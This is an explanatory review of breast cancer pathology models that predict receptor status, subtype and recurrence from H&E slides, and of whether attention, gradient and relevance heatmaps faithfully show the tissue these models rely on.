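# Explaining breast cancer pathology models: whether saliency and attention maps show what the models use

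## How a model predicts a tumour's profile from a stained slide

Computational pathology is the use of machine learning on digital images of tissue. In breast cancer it works mostly with the H&E slide, a thin section of tumour stained with haematoxylin and eosin, which pathologists examine for almost every patient. Models trained on these slides can detect tumour and tell its types apart. They can also predict properties that the slide does not show directly, such as whether the cancer cells carry the oestrogen receptor, how active a particular gene is, or how likely the disease is to return. Couture (2022), in *Deep Learning-Based Prediction of Molecular Tumor Biomarkers from H&E*, reviewed dozens of such studies, covering more than ten types of cancer. Predicting these properties from the H&E slide is attractive because the slide is already available, while molecular tests are slow and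 expensive, some laboratories cannot offer them, and a small biopsy may not hold enough tissue for all of them.

Researchers often publish such a model with heatmaps, which colour each small region of the slide by a score meant to indicate how much that region mattered to the prediction. *Beyond Attention Heatmaps* (Jamshidi Idaji, Hense and colleagues, 2026) describes using these maps to check that a model relies on sensible tissue and to search for tissue patterns not yet linked to the disease. The paper adds that hardly anyone has investigated whether the maps are valid.

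### What the slide shows and what the clinic measures

Haematoxylin binds to DNA and turns cell nuclei blue. Eosin colours the cytoplasm and most connective tissue pink, orange and red, according to *Semi-Supervised Nests of Melanocytes Segmentation Method Using Convolutional Autoencoders*, a 2020 paper on skin slides. The stained slide shows the shape and arrangement of cells, such as how large and irregular the nuclei are, whether the cells form tubes, and where immune cells have gathered. No colour marks a particular receptor or gene. Laboratories cannot fully standardise the stain, so similar tissue may look different from one laboratory to the next.

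Pathologists turn part of this picture into a grade. For invasive cancer, which has spread into the surrounding breast tissue, Allison, Krishnamurti and colleagues (2026) prescribe the Nottingham system in protocols that accompany their *Protocol for the Examination of Biopsy Specimens from Patients with Ductal Carcinoma In Situ*. The pathologist scores three features from 1 to 3: how much of the tumour forms tubules, how much the nuclei vary in size and shape, and how many dividing cells appear in ten microscope fields in the most active area. The total determines the grade, from 1 (closest to normal tissue) to 3.

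Treatment also depends on three proteins, which the laboratory detects with a different method, immunohistochemistry (IHC). An antibody attaches to one chosen protein, and a dye marks where it has attached. Two of the proteins, the oestrogen receptor (ER) and the progesterone receptor (PR), sit in the cell nucleus and let hormones stimulate the tumour's growth. Drugs such as tamoxifen can block this effect. The College of American Pathologists classifies a tumour as ER-negative if fewer than 1% of its cancer cell nuclei stain, as "low positive" from 1% to 10%, and as positive above that. About 75% to 80% of invasive breast cancers are ER-positive.

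The third protein, HER2, sits on the cell membrane. In 10% to 20% of breast cancers, extra copies of its gene produce too much of it, and these tumours can be treated with drugs against HER2. Pathologists score the membrane stain from 0 to 3+. A score of 3+ is positive, while 2+ is equivocal and leads the laboratory to count gene copies by in situ hybridisation. Lower scores used to count as negative. *International expert consensus recommendations for HER2 reporting* (van Deurzen, Mir and colleagues, 2026) describes the negative category as evolving, because a newer drug, trastuzumab deruxtecan, prolongs survival in metastatic cancers with very little HER2. In trials of the drug, a tumour was "HER2-low" if it scored 1+, or 2+ without extra gene copies, and "HER2-ultralow" if a faint, incomplete stain appeared in at most 10% of its cells. A model trained on "HER2-negative" as a single class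 therefore groups together patients whom oncologists may now treat differently.

Other tests measure the activity of many genes at once. PAM50 uses the expression of 50 genes to assign a tumour to one of four intrinsic subtypes. Kubiak, Bidzińska and colleagues (2026) summarise the subtypes in *Advances in Breast Cancer Diagnostics*: luminal A tumours are ER-positive, grow slowly and have an excellent prognosis; luminal B tumours are also ER-positive but proliferate more; HER2-enriched tumours respond to drugs against HER2; and basal-like tumours mostly lack all three proteins and proliferate fast. The commercial version of PAM50, Prosigna, adds a risk-of-recurrence score. The best-known alternative, Oncotype DX, uses 21 genes to compute a recurrence score from 0 to 100, which doctors use to decide on chemotherapy. In the TAILORx trial of 10,273 women, those who scored 11 to 25 had no overall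 benefit from adding chemotherapy to hormone treatment.

Where gene tests are unavailable, doctors approximate the subtypes from IHC. *Molecular Subtypes and Survival Patterns in Female Breast Cancer* (2025) gives the rules agreed on at expert conferences in St. Gallen. For example, a tumour with hormone receptors, no HER2 and a low level of the proliferation marker Ki-67 counts as luminal A. The IHC subtypes only loosely match the gene-based ones. *Comparison of a Novel MRNA-Based Breast Cancer Subtyping Assay with PAM50* (2026) studied tumours that were ER-positive and HER2-negative by IHC, and kept those that PAM50 classified as basal-like or HER2-enriched because the two classifications are not equivalent. A model that predicts "subtype" may therefore have learned either the IHC label or the gene-based one, and a reader needs to know which.

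None of these molecules is visible on an H&E slide, but their effects on the tissue may be. According to the College of American Pathologists, almost all grade 1 cancers are ER-positive, and a low-grade ductal cancer that tests ER-negative or HER2-positive is unusual enough that the laboratory should recheck the result. Receptor status can be predicted from the slide because it correlates with tissue architecture. This correlation also means that a model can predict receptor status correctly by detecting the tumour's grade.

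### One slide through a current model

A scanner first turns the glass slide into a whole-slide image, which can measure 100,000 by 100,000 pixels. Ordinary networks can't process an image that large at once, so software discards the empty background and cuts the tissue into small squares called patches, typically thousands per slide.

Each patch then goes through an encoder, a network that converts the image into a list of numbers called an embedding. Patches that look alike in ways the encoder has learned to detect get similar embeddings. Early studies used encoders trained on everyday photographs, while current ones use pathology foundation models such as UNI2 and Virchow2, which were trained on very large numbers of unlabelled patches. Most teams keep the encoder frozen, meaning its weights stay fixed while the rest of the model learns the task. This saves much computation and lets the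 later stages train on all the patches of a slide together.

Next, an aggregator combines the thousands of patch embeddings into a single embedding for the slide. Three designs are common:

- An attention aggregator gives every patch a weight and takes the weighted average of the embeddings.
- A transformer aggregator first updates each patch's embedding using those of the other patches, so that the effect of one patch can depend on what else is on the slide.
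- A Mamba aggregator also models such interactions, but by processing the patches as a sequence, at a cost that grows only in proportion to their number, before it takes an attention-weighted average.

A prediction head, usually a very small network, turns the slide embedding into the output. For a yes-or-no property such as ER status the output is a score for each class; for gene expression it is one number. Survival takes an extra step. In the version that Jamshidi Idaji and colleagues use, the head divides time into intervals and estimates for each interval *k* the hazard *h*ₖ, the probability that the event happens in that interval if it has not happened before. The probability of remaining free of the event beyond interval *k* is then

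*S*ₖ = (1 − *h*₁)(1 − *h*₂) … (1 − *h*ₖ),

and the risk score is minus the sum of these probabilities. With invented hazards of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5, the probabilities are 0.9, 0.72 and 0.36, and the risk score is −1.98. A patient with higher hazards gets a score closer to zero, which means higher risk.

A heatmap works backwards from the model's output to the patches. It usually covers only the head and the aggregator, not the encoder. Such a map can give each patch a score, but it cannot show which cells inside a patch the encoder responded to.

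### One label for thousands of patches

During training, the model receives the patches of a slide and a single label for all of them, such as "ER-positive". This is called multiple instance learning (MIL). In its original form, MIL assumes that each patch has its own hidden label and that the slide is positive if at least one patch is. This assumption suits the search for metastases, where one patch of tumour is enough to make the slide positive, but it fits a recurrence score badly because no single patch has one. Jamshidi Idaji and colleagues therefore assume only that some unknown function connects the whole set of patches to the label.

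For most molecular properties, nobody can label the individual patches of a slide. Couture points out that a pathologist typically cannot tell which regions of a tumour correspond to a mutation or a genomic subtype. A standard gene-expression test extracts RNA from a piece of tissue, which mixes the contents of all its cells, and returns one result for the whole piece. IHC is the exception, because the stain shows where in the tissue a protein is. Couture describes a study by Gamble and colleagues that aligned H&E slides with ER, PR and HER2 stains of the same tumours, had pathologists score small tiles for each receptor, and trained models on those tiles. But aligned pairs of slides are scarce, and training sets ordinarily contain only the summary in the patient's report.

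A slide's single label can hide differences within the tumour. The reporting template by Allison and colleagues has a field for tumours in which one cluster of cells stains 3+ for HER2 and another does not, and the 3+ part need only exceed 10% of the cancer. Early models often gave the slide's label to every patch and averaged the patch predictions. If the 3+ part were near that minimum, most of the patch labels would be wrong. MIL avoids this error by leaving the patches unlabelled, but then there are no patch labels to correct a model that picks the wrong patches.

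Suppose the ER-negative tumours in a collection of slides tend to have large, irregular nuclei and dense bands of lymphocytes (a type of immune cell) around them. One model might rely on the nuclei and another on the lymphocytes. If the two features always occur together, both models give the same outputs. Training compares only the output with the label, so it does not favour either model. Their outputs differ later, on a tumour that has one feature without the other.

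### Measuring how often the model is right

Papers on this topic often use four measures. The table gives invented counts for a model that predicts ER status on 200 slides, with IHC as the reference.

| | Model: ER-positive | Model: ER-negative | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| IHC: ER-positive | 144 | 16 | 160 |
| IHC: ER-negative | 12 | 28 | 40 |

Sensitivity is the share of truly positive cases that the model calls positive, here 144 of 160, or 90%. Specificity is the share of truly negative cases that it calls negative, here 28 of 40, or 70%. Balanced accuracy is the average of the two, 80%. Plain accuracy is higher, at 86%, but means little when one class is so common. A model that called every slide ER-positive would have a plain accuracy of 80% on these slides, but a balanced accuracy of 50%.

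All these figures depend on the threshold at which a score counts as positive, but the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) does not. The AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen positive slide gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one, so random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ordering gives 1. The 200 slides form 160 × 40 = 6,400 such pairs, and a model with an AUROC of 0.90 would score the positive slide higher in 5,760 of them.

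Performance varies widely with the task. The models that Jamshidi Idaji and colleagues trained had AUROCs of 0.97 to 1.00 for finding tumour in CAMELYON16, a public collection of lymph node slides, but only 0.62 to 0.71 for predicting a mutation in the gene *TP53* from lung cancer slides. A pathologist can see tumour on a slide, whereas a model can detect a mutation only if it changes the tissue's appearance. A high AUROC also doesn't show which tissue the model used, since the nuclei model and the lymphocyte model above would have the same AUROC.

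### Faithful maps and plausible maps

Heatmaps are supposed to fill this gap, but they can fail in a way that is easy to miss. A heatmap is faithful to the degree that it reflects what determines the model's output, and plausible to the degree that it looks right to an expert. Faithfulness depends on the model and plausibility on the expert's expectations, so a heatmap can have either property without the other.

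Take the model that relies on lymphocytes, and suppose that it gives a slide a score of 0.90 for "ER-negative". One heatmap colours the nests of cancer cells. A pathologist finds it convincing, because cancer cells are where one looks for the receptor. Yet when someone removes the coloured patches and runs the model again, the score is still 0.88. The map is plausible and unfaithful. A second heatmap colours the bands of lymphocytes and leaves the cancer cells pale. The pathologist suspects a fault in the software, but without those patches the score falls to 0.55. This map is faithful, and its odd appearance is the useful thing about it, since it exposes how the model works. (The numbers are again invented.)

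Anyone who judged the two maps by eye would choose the wrong one. Jamshidi Idaji and colleagues warn of this kind of confirmation bias, in which developers and doctors read an untested map as showing what they already expect, whether or not it reflects the model. They argue that developers should check a map against the model's output before any expert assesses it by eye.

Even a faithful map settles only one of three questions, and published work often runs them together.

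A map is **faithful** if it reflects what the model uses. One can test this with only the model and the slide, by changing the input and recording what happens to the output.

**Does the model rely on the right biology?** The lymphocyte model has found a real association in its training slides, but it would misjudge an inflamed ER-positive tumour. Even if a map showed perfectly what the model uses, the model would still be relying on a shortcut, a feature that accompanies the label in the data but isn't the property itself. Judging whether a model does this requires knowing what the highlighted tissue is and how the model behaves on slides where the feature and the label don't occur together.

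Checking whether a map highlights the tissue that contains a molecule requires a separate measurement of where the molecule is. This could be an IHC stain of a neighbouring section or spatial transcriptomics, which measures gene expression at known positions in the tissue. A mismatch doesn't necessarily mean the map is wrong, because a model may legitimately infer a gene's activity from changes in the surrounding tissue, and a faithful map would then highlight places where the gene is inactive. A match can also be misleading. In an ER-positive tumour the receptor is in the cancer cells, so any map that highlights tumour and not fat will overlap with the ER stain, even one that a pathologist drew by hand without running the model.

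## Attention maps: how they are made and why a high weight is not a contribution

Most heatmaps of multiple instance learning models show attention weights, according to *xMIL* (2024), which proposes a different kind of map. The aggregator already computes these weights to make its prediction, so the map requires no extra computation. Researchers still build on the weights. *SCALE* (2026), for example, uses those of models for breast and five other kinds of pathology to help determine which tissue features go with which class.

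### How a patch gets its weight

*Attention-based Deep Multiple Instance Learning* (Ilse, Tomczak and Welling, 2018) introduced the method. Earlier aggregators combined patches by a fixed rule, usually the average or the maximum, whereas this model learns how much each patch should count.

Call the embedding of patch *k* *x*ₖ. A small network first turns it into a single number, the patch's score:

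*s*ₖ = *w* · tanh(*V x*ₖ)

The matrix *V* mixes the entries of the embedding into a new list of numbers, the function tanh squeezes each of them to between −1 and 1, and the vector *w* adds them up with learned weights. Because tanh is almost a straight line for small inputs, Ilse and colleagues worried that this score could not express complicated relations. They therefore added a gate, a second matrix *U* followed by a sigmoid function, which squeezes numbers to between 0 and 1:

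*s*ₖ = *w* · [tanh(*V x*ₖ) ⊙ sigmoid(*U x*ₖ)]

The symbol ⊙ means multiplying the two lists entry by entry, so a gate value near 0 shrinks an entry to nearly 0, and a value near 1 leaves it almost unchanged.

A softmax then converts the scores into weights:

*a*ₖ = exp(*s*ₖ) / Σⱼ exp(*s*ⱼ)

The weights are all positive and sum to 1, however many patches the slide has. For example, if a slide has three patches, A, B and C, with scores of 1.79, 1.10 and 0, the exponentials are about 6, 3 and 1, so the weights are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The slide embedding is the weighted average *z* = Σₖ *a*ₖ *x*ₖ.

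In the simplest case the prediction head is linear. It multiplies each entry of *z* by a learned number and adds up the results, *y* = *c* · *z* (leaving out a constant). The same output can be written patch by patch:

*y* = Σₖ *a*ₖ *e*ₖ, where *e*ₖ = *c* · *x*ₖ

Here *e*ₖ is the evidence in patch *k* for the class, which is also the output the model would give for a slide containing only that patch. The weight depends on *V*, *U* and *w*, while the evidence depends on *c*. Training links the two loosely. It raises the attention scores of patches whose evidence is above the current output on a positive slide, or below it on a negative slide. Ilse and colleagues therefore hoped that the patches responsible for a positive label would get high weights, but they called the weights only a proxy for patch-level scores.

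### From weights to colours

To draw a map, Ilse and colleagues rescaled the weights of each image so that the smallest became 0 and the largest 1. Patches A, B and C would get 1, 0.4 and 0. Some patch on every slide therefore gets the strongest colour. If 10,000 patches all have weights between 0.00009 and 0.00011, the model does little more than average them, yet the rescaled map looks as vivid as one in which a dozen patches hold nearly all the weight.

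Early evidence for attention maps came from Ilse and colleagues, who labelled small colon images as positive if they contained at least one epithelial cell. The resulting map largely matched the cells that experts had marked as epithelial. This was an easy case because a visible cell defined the label, which isn't true of receptor status or a recurrence score.

Transformer aggregators need an extra step because they have several layers, and each layer has parallel tables of weights, with one weight for every pair of patches. Attention rollout is a common way to combine them. For each layer, the software averages the parallel tables into one, adds an identity table for the part of each embedding that bypasses the layer, and rescales the rows to sum to 1. It then multiplies the tables of successive layers and takes the row for the slide embedding, which gives one number per patch. Rollout uses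 only the attention weights, not the other operations the layers apply to the embeddings.

Rollout maps can be poor at locating tumour. Chraki, Marza and colleagues (2026), in *CAR-MIL*, tested a transformer called TransMIL on the lymph node slides of CAMELYON16. TransMIL told slides with metastases from those without with an AUROC of 0.999. They measured how well its rollout map picked out the tumour patches using the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC), which is 1 if every tumour patch ranks above every other patch. The map scored 0.28. The map from a plain attention model scored 0.93, although that model's AUROC was slightly lower, at 0.987. TransMIL could hardly sort the slides so well without using the tumour, so its rollout map probably fails to show what the model uses.

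### Three patches

Suppose the output of the three-patch model is a score for "ER-positive". Patch A is fibrous tissue with evidence 0.1, B contains well-formed tubules with evidence 3, and C contains irregular nuclei with evidence −2. (The numbers are invented.)

| Patch | Weight | Evidence | Weight × evidence | Output without this patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.06 | 1.75 |
| B | 0.3 | 3 | 0.90 | −0.20 |
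| C | 0.1 | −2 | −0.20 | 1.07 |

The output is 0.06 + 0.90 − 0.20 = 0.76. Patch A has the strongest colour on the attention map but contributes only 0.06 to the output. Without A, the softmax divides all the weight between B and C in the same 3:1 ratio as before, giving them 0.75 and 0.25. The output rises to 2.25 − 0.50 = 1.75, so removing A makes the model more confident.

In general, removing patch *k* changes the output by *a*ₖ(*y* − *e*ₖ)/(1 − *a*ₖ). The sign depends on whether the patch's evidence is above or below the slide's output. Patch A has slightly positive evidence but still lowers the average, because it takes up weight that would otherwise go mostly to patch B. A patch's "contribution" can therefore mean its share of the sum or the effect of removing it, and the attention weight is neither of these. For A, the two differ by a factor of more than ten.

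The weights also have no sign. C counts against the prediction, but a higher weight would only make it look more important. *Additive MIL* (Javed, Juyal and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of benign tissue that resembles cancer. A model may give this tissue a high weight because it is evidence against cancer, and someone reading the map would take it for suspected tumour.

The weights are also the same for every class. A model that distinguishes the four intrinsic subtypes has a separate *c* for each, so each patch has four evidence values but only one weight. Patch A might have evidence of 0.1 for luminal A and 4 for basal-like, but the attention map would be the same for both.

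A weight also depends on the rest of the slide. If the scanner had captured ten more patches with the same score as A, A's weight would fall from 0.6 to 0.09, although its tissue and evidence had not changed. For this reason, comparing colours between two slides is risky even without the rescaling.

With a linear head, anyone with access to the model can correct the map by multiplying each patch's weight by its evidence. Many heads have a hidden layer, however, which makes the output depend on combinations of patches. For example, a head might output 0 until the total evidence passes 0.5 and then output the excess. Two patches that each add 0.4 would together produce an output of 0.3, but neither would produce anything alone. Javed and colleagues point out that attention weights don't capture such interactions because the interactions arise after the weighting. For the same reason, patches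 with low weights can still contribute substantially, as *Label-free Concept Based Multiple Instance Learning for Gigapixel Histopathology* (2025) notes.

### The dispute in language processing

Researchers had already argued about whether attention weights explain predictions in models that weight the words of a text. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, found that the weights often did not correlate with other measures of a word's importance, such as how strongly the output responds to small changes in the word. They also replaced the attention weights in trained models with very different ones and often got nearly the same prediction. They concluded that standard attention does not provide meaningful explanations.

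Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, found Jain and Wallace's comparison with other measures convincing but objected to how they replaced the weights. A trained model computes its attention weights using parameters learned together with its other parameters. Jain and Wallace instead chose new weights for each text separately, so they had not shown that any actual model would produce them. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that a map can be *an* explanation without being the only one.

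They proposed four tests:

- **Equal weights.** If a model does as well with equal weights for all words, its attention can't explain much. On one set of news articles the F1 score, which combines sensitivity with the share of positive calls that are correct, was 0.964 with learned weights and 0.960 with equal ones. For diagnosing diabetes from hospital discharge notes it fell from 0.775 to 0.706.
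- **Repeat training.** They trained the same model from eight random starting points to see how much the weights vary anyway. For patients without diabetes they varied a great deal.
- **Reuse.** They passed the weights to a simpler model that processes each word in isolation. On the diabetes notes it had an F1 score of 0.404 with equal weights, 0.699 with weights it learned itself and 0.753 with those of the original model, so the original weights did carry information about the words.
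- **A trained imitator.** They trained a second model to copy the first one's predictions with weights as different as possible. On film reviews it succeeded, with an F1 score of 0.905 against the original's 0.902. But when they gave the imitator's weights to the simpler model, it scored only 0.700, against 0.905 with the original weights.

Wiegreffe and Pinter took this to mean that attention learns something real about the link between words and prediction. They also conceded that the imitators should worry anyone who wants a single faithful account of the model. *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024) notes that both sides relied mainly on experiments, and cites later work in which the answer depends on the language task. Others tried to improve the weights. One correction listed in *Order in the Court* (2021) accounts for the size of the vector each weight multiplies, since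 a large vector with a small weight can matter more than a small vector with a large weight.

### What carries over to slides

Slides leave more freedom to choose other weights. The film reviews averaged 179 words, whereas a slide has thousands of patches, and the output may still be a single number. The problem appears even with three patches. Weights of 0.10, 0.51 and 0.39 for A, B and C also give 0.76, but they make A the palest patch on the map. Wiegreffe and Pinter's answer applies too, because the model did compute 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Those weights correctly describe one step of its calculation, but not the whole calculation.

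The equal-weights test is easy to apply to pathology, since many papers already include a model that averages the patches. On CAMELYON16, Chraki and colleagues found an AUROC of 0.625 for averaging and 0.987 for attention, because metastases can be tiny and averaging dilutes their signal. For *TP53* mutations in lung cancer, averaging scored 0.745 and attention 0.740. Ilse and colleagues had a similar result when predicting whether cancer was present in 58 breast images, with 0.796 for averaging and 0.799 for gated attention. An attention map from the *TP53* model shows a step the model could do without. Attention may well be least informative for molecular properties that affect the whole tumour, where a doctor has no other way to see what the model used.

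The language models in the dispute mixed information from neighbouring words into each word's embedding before weighting it, so a weight on one word was partly a weight on its neighbours. A plain attention aggregator avoids this problem when the encoder is frozen, because the encoder processes each patch separately. Transformer and Mamba aggregators reintroduce the problem because they mix information between patches before the final average.

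Wiegreffe and Pinter also defended attention as a source of plausible explanations. These may be enough for some users of language models, but they don't help a pathologist find out whether a model has learned a shortcut.

### Making the contributions add up

Javed and colleagues changed the model so that its output is a sum of patch contributions. An ordinary attention model averages the patches and then applies the head *g*. Additive MIL applies the head to each weighted patch and then adds up the results:

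ordinary: *y* = *g*(Σₖ *a*ₖ *x*ₖ)  additive: *y* = Σₖ *g*(*a*ₖ *x*ₖ)

The two are identical when the head is linear, so the three-patch model is already additive. They differ when the head is more complex, and then only the additive version gives every patch a definite, signed contribution for each class.

Javed and colleagues also link these contributions to Shapley values, which in game theory credit each player with the average difference they make across all possible teams. The link holds only if the attention weights stay fixed when a patch is dropped. When someone actually deletes a patch, the model recomputes the weights, and the effect can be very different. Patch A contributes +0.06, but removing it raises the output by 0.99. An additive map shows exactly how the model reached its output on this slide, but it can't be used to predict the output if the slide were altered.

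In their own tests, the change raised the AUROC on CAMELYON16 from 0.750 to 0.846 and moved it by no more than 0.005 on lung and kidney cancer subtypes. To evaluate the maps, they compared them with a pathologist's outlines of the tumour. The additive contributions had an AUPRC of 0.42, and the attention weights of the same model had 0.36. This measures how well the maps agree with the pathologist, not whether they show what the model used. The tests did not include removing patches to see how the prediction changed. The maps did help to explain mistakes. In one benign lymph node that the model classified as malignant, the positive contributions came from germinal centres, which are normal clusters of immune cells.

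Additive MIL's advantage over plain attention in finding tumour shrinks with a better encoder. Javed and colleagues used an encoder pretrained on everyday photographs. With the pathology encoder UNI, Chraki and colleagues measured an AUPRC of 0.934 for additive MIL and 0.932 for plain attention. As *xMIL* points out, an additive head also can't represent interactions between patches. Chraki and colleagues tested this on sets of handwritten digits that were positive if they contained two consecutive digits, such as 2 and 3. Additive MIL had an AUROC of 0.81, plain attention 0.86 and TransMIL 0.95. Adding a transformer before the additive head restores the interactions, but each contribution then belongs to an embedding that already contains information from other patches.

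### Training attention against counterfactuals

*Counterfactual Intervention in Attention Multiple Instance Learning For Digital Pathology* (Chraki, Marza and colleagues, 2026) introduced another approach, CIA-MIL, which keeps the ordinary architecture but changes what the attention learns. It compares the prediction under the learned weights with the prediction under random weights, and trains the model so that the choice of weights matters to the prediction.

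The same group's later method, CAR-MIL, learns the alternative weights instead of drawing them at random. During training it has two attention networks that weight the same embeddings and share one classifier. The training loss has three parts:

*L* = *L*(classification) + *α L*(difference) + *λ L*(distance)

The classification term penalises wrong predictions by the main network. The difference term shrinks as the main network's score for the correct class rises further above the second network's, and the distance term keeps the two sets of attention scores close together. Training therefore pushes the second network towards a small shift in attention that lowers the score for the correct class. Its attention weights provide an additional map, intended to show tissue that counts against the prediction.

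Chraki and colleagues compared the methods using UNI embeddings. The table gives AUROC in percent, except for BRACS, a collection of breast slides with seven classes, where it gives balanced accuracy.

| Model | Breast cancer subtype | *TP53* in lung cancer | BRACS | CAMELYON16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain attention | 95.3 | 74.0 | 38.2 | 98.7 |
| Additive MIL | 93.7 | 73.3 | 38.3 | 98.2 |
| CIA-MIL | 94.5 | 77.5 | 37.6 | 99.2 |
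| CAR-MIL, absolute distance | 95.5 | 76.4 | 40.8 | 99.9 |
| CAR-MIL, cosine distance | 95.0 | 78.1 | 43.1 | 99.3 |

None of the methods reduces accuracy much, and CAR-MIL may improve it on the hard tasks. But the *TP53* results had standard deviations of 2.5 to 5 points, so the ranking of methods on *TP53* is uncertain.

It is harder to tell whether the maps became more faithful. Chraki and colleagues again used sets of digits, this time in four classes according to whether a set contains an 8, a 9, both or neither. Because the rule is known, it is clear which digits support or refute each label. Averaged over both kinds of evidence, the AUPRC rose from 0.53 for plain attention to 0.90 for CAR-MIL. But for supporting evidence alone, it was 0.87 for both. The whole gain came from refuting evidence, for which plain attention has no map, so the researchers had used its weights in reverse. Passing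 each digit through the plain attention model on its own, with no retraining, gave an average of 0.88, so a better method of explaining that model could already show most of what CAR-MIL's maps did.

They also removed patches from breast cancer slides, starting with the most important. CAR-MIL's confidence fell steadily, while the plain model's did not. But they ranked CAR-MIL's patches by the difference between its two attention maps, so the test supports that difference and not the main attention map alone. CIA-MIL also lost more confidence than plain attention when its top patches were removed. Both comparisons involve different models as well as different maps, and a model that depends on fewer patches will lose confidence faster even if its map is no better. Comparing several maps of one model, as Jamshidi Idaji and colleagues did, avoids this problem.

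The cosine version of CAR-MIL has the better results on *TP53* and BRACS, but its second map is less consistent. Across BRACS slides, the correlation between the main and second maps averaged 0.20, with a standard deviation of 0.63. The two maps must nearly match on some slides and be nearly opposite on others, which makes it hard to read the second map as "tissue against the diagnosis".

### Selecting evidence separately

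Li and Su (2026) argue in *GCE-MIL* that a model should learn to select its evidence as a separate task, rather than take it from the weights it uses for classification. They call a set of patches sufficient if the model gives nearly the same output with only those patches, and necessary if the output changes substantially without them. A third criterion, recoverability, requires that the output stay about the same when continuous importance scores are converted into a definite list of patches.

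Attention did poorly on the first two tests. Averaged over nine datasets, keeping only the patches it ranked highest lowered the models' scores by 0.078, and removing those patches lowered the scores by only 0.033. Random patches did worse. Keeping only those lowered the scores by 0.180, and removing them caused no loss, so the attention ranking does contain information.

Redundancy among patches can explain the small effect of removal without counting against attention. Li and Su searched BRACS slides for groups of eight patches, where each group was enough on its own to preserve the prediction. They found an average of 2.2 non-overlapping groups per slide, and 73% of slides had at least two. If one group is removed, the model can still make the same prediction from another. A patch may therefore have influenced the output even though removing it changes nothing, and a single ranking can't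 show that the groups are interchangeable.

GCE-MIL gives each patch in an existing model a gate, which is a number between 0 and 1 that scales the patch's influence. Training limits the average gate to about 0.05 and favours patches that match written descriptions such as "gland formation" or "necrotic tumor cells". A pathology model for images and text compares these descriptions with the tissue. Finally, the software keeps the patches whose gate exceeds 0.5 and adds others until the selection covers the described features well enough.

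Keeping only the selected patches raised the average score by 0.004, and removing them lowered it by 0.176. This is a direct test of faithfulness, and the selection clearly passed. Macro-F1, the F1 score averaged over classes, also improved slightly, by 0.024 on average. However, the gate suppresses the other patches during training, so it is unsurprising that the model works without them. The selection explains the retrained model but reveals little about an older one that a hospital may already be using. And because the written descriptions steer the selection towards features that pathologists recognise, a pathologist's approval is weak evidence that the selection is right.

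### Testing whether an attended patch is abnormal

Hashimoto, Nishino and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Testing for Multiple Instance Learning via Selective Inference*, do not change the model, so it loses no accuracy. They test whether a high-attention patch differs from normal tissue by more than chance. For each such patch, their method finds the most similar patches in a collection from normal slides, picks the most central of these as a reference, and measures the distance between the embeddings of the patch and the reference.

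An ordinary significance test would be invalid here because the data determined which two patches to compare. Testing the most striking patches as if they had been picked in advance can produce too many false positives. Selective inference corrects for this by calculating how likely such a large distance would be among only the datasets that would have led to the same choice.

On CAMELYON16, at a significance level of 5%, the test flagged 3.7% of 297 high-attention patches from normal slides, about the intended false-alarm rate, and 57% of 1,962 from slides with metastases. The other 43% of high-attention patches from slides with metastases did not differ detectably from normal tissue, although an attention map would have coloured them strongly. The experimental conditions were favourable, because the slides came from a single hospital and the metastases were all large.

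The test does not measure faithfulness, since it leaves out the effect of a patch on the output. Patch A could differ greatly from normal tissue and still supply only 0.06 of 0.76. The test also suits detecting tumour better than predicting receptor status. Cancer cells differ from normal tissue whether or not they carry the oestrogen receptor, so a significant result would confirm that the model attended to tumour, but not whether anything there indicated ER status.

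## Gradient and relevance maps: tracing the output back to the tissue

An attention map shows one intermediate step of a model's calculation. Gradient and relevance methods instead start at an output, such as the score for "ER-positive", and work back through the prediction head and the aggregator to the input, so they can give a separate map for each class. Most of these methods also distinguish evidence for a class from evidence against it. Gradient and relevance methods work on models that are already trained.

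### Gradients

A gradient measures how fast the output changes when one input number changes slightly. In a slide model the inputs are the entries of the patch embeddings. Let *x*ₖᵢ be entry *i* of patch *k*, and *y* the output. Squared-gradient saliency gives patch *k* the score

Σᵢ (∂*y*/∂*x*ₖᵢ)²

This score is never negative, so it can't separate evidence for a class from evidence against it. It also doesn't account for how much of a feature is present. If *y* = 3*x*, the gradient is 3 whether *x* is 0 or 10, so a feature missing from the patch scores as high as an abundant one.

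Gradient × input corrects both faults by multiplying each gradient by the entry itself:

Σᵢ *x*ₖᵢ · ∂*y*/∂*x*ₖᵢ

In a linear model, gradient × input is exactly what each input adds to the output. A slide model isn't linear, even with a linear head, because changing a patch also changes its attention weight. In the three-patch example, holding the attention weights fixed gives A, B and C scores of 0.06, 0.90 and −0.20, which are each patch's weight times its evidence. If the gradient also passes through the attention network, and the attention score is a plain weighted sum of the embedding's entries, the scores become −0.65, 1.64 and −0.20. A's score is now negative because A takes weight away from B, which agrees with the earlier result that removing A raises the output.

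The method is weaker in deep networks, where gradients can vary so erratically between similar inputs that they resemble noise. Researchers call this the shattered gradients problem.

Grad-CAM works on a single image that passes through a convolutional network, a type of network that slides small filters across the image. Each filter in the last convolutional layer produces a feature map *A*ₘ, a grid showing where it responded. Grad-CAM averages the gradient of the class score over all positions in that grid to get one number *α*ₘ, and then computes

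max(0, Σₘ *α*ₘ *A*ₘ)

Grad-CAM produces a coarse grid of positive values, and software enlarges this grid to the size of the image. The map has only the resolution of the last layer, and it doesn't show evidence against a class. Ghasemi, Hashtarkhani and colleagues (2024) reviewed 30 breast cancer studies in *Explainable artificial intelligence in breast cancer detection and risk prediction* and found Grad-CAM among the methods used.

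### Saturation and integrated gradients

All of these methods can miss a feature that has already had its full effect. Take the function

*f*(*x*) = 1 − max(0, 1 − *x*)

The function *f* rises from 0 to 1 as *x* goes from 0 to 1, then stays at 1. Here *x* could stand for the amount of some tissue feature and *f* for the model's confidence. At *x* = 2 the function is flat, so the gradient and gradient × input are both 0, even though removing the feature would lower the output from 1 to 0.

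Integrated gradients deals with this saturation by averaging the gradient along a straight path from a baseline input *b* to the actual input:

IG = (*x* − *b*) · ∫₀¹ *f*′(*b* + *α*(*x* − *b*)) d*α*

With *b* = 0 and *x* = 2, the gradient is 1 along the first half of the path and 0 along the second, so the average is 0.5 and the score is 2 × 0.5 = 1. This equals *f*(2) − *f*(0). The scores always add up to the difference between the model's outputs for the input and the baseline, a property called completeness.

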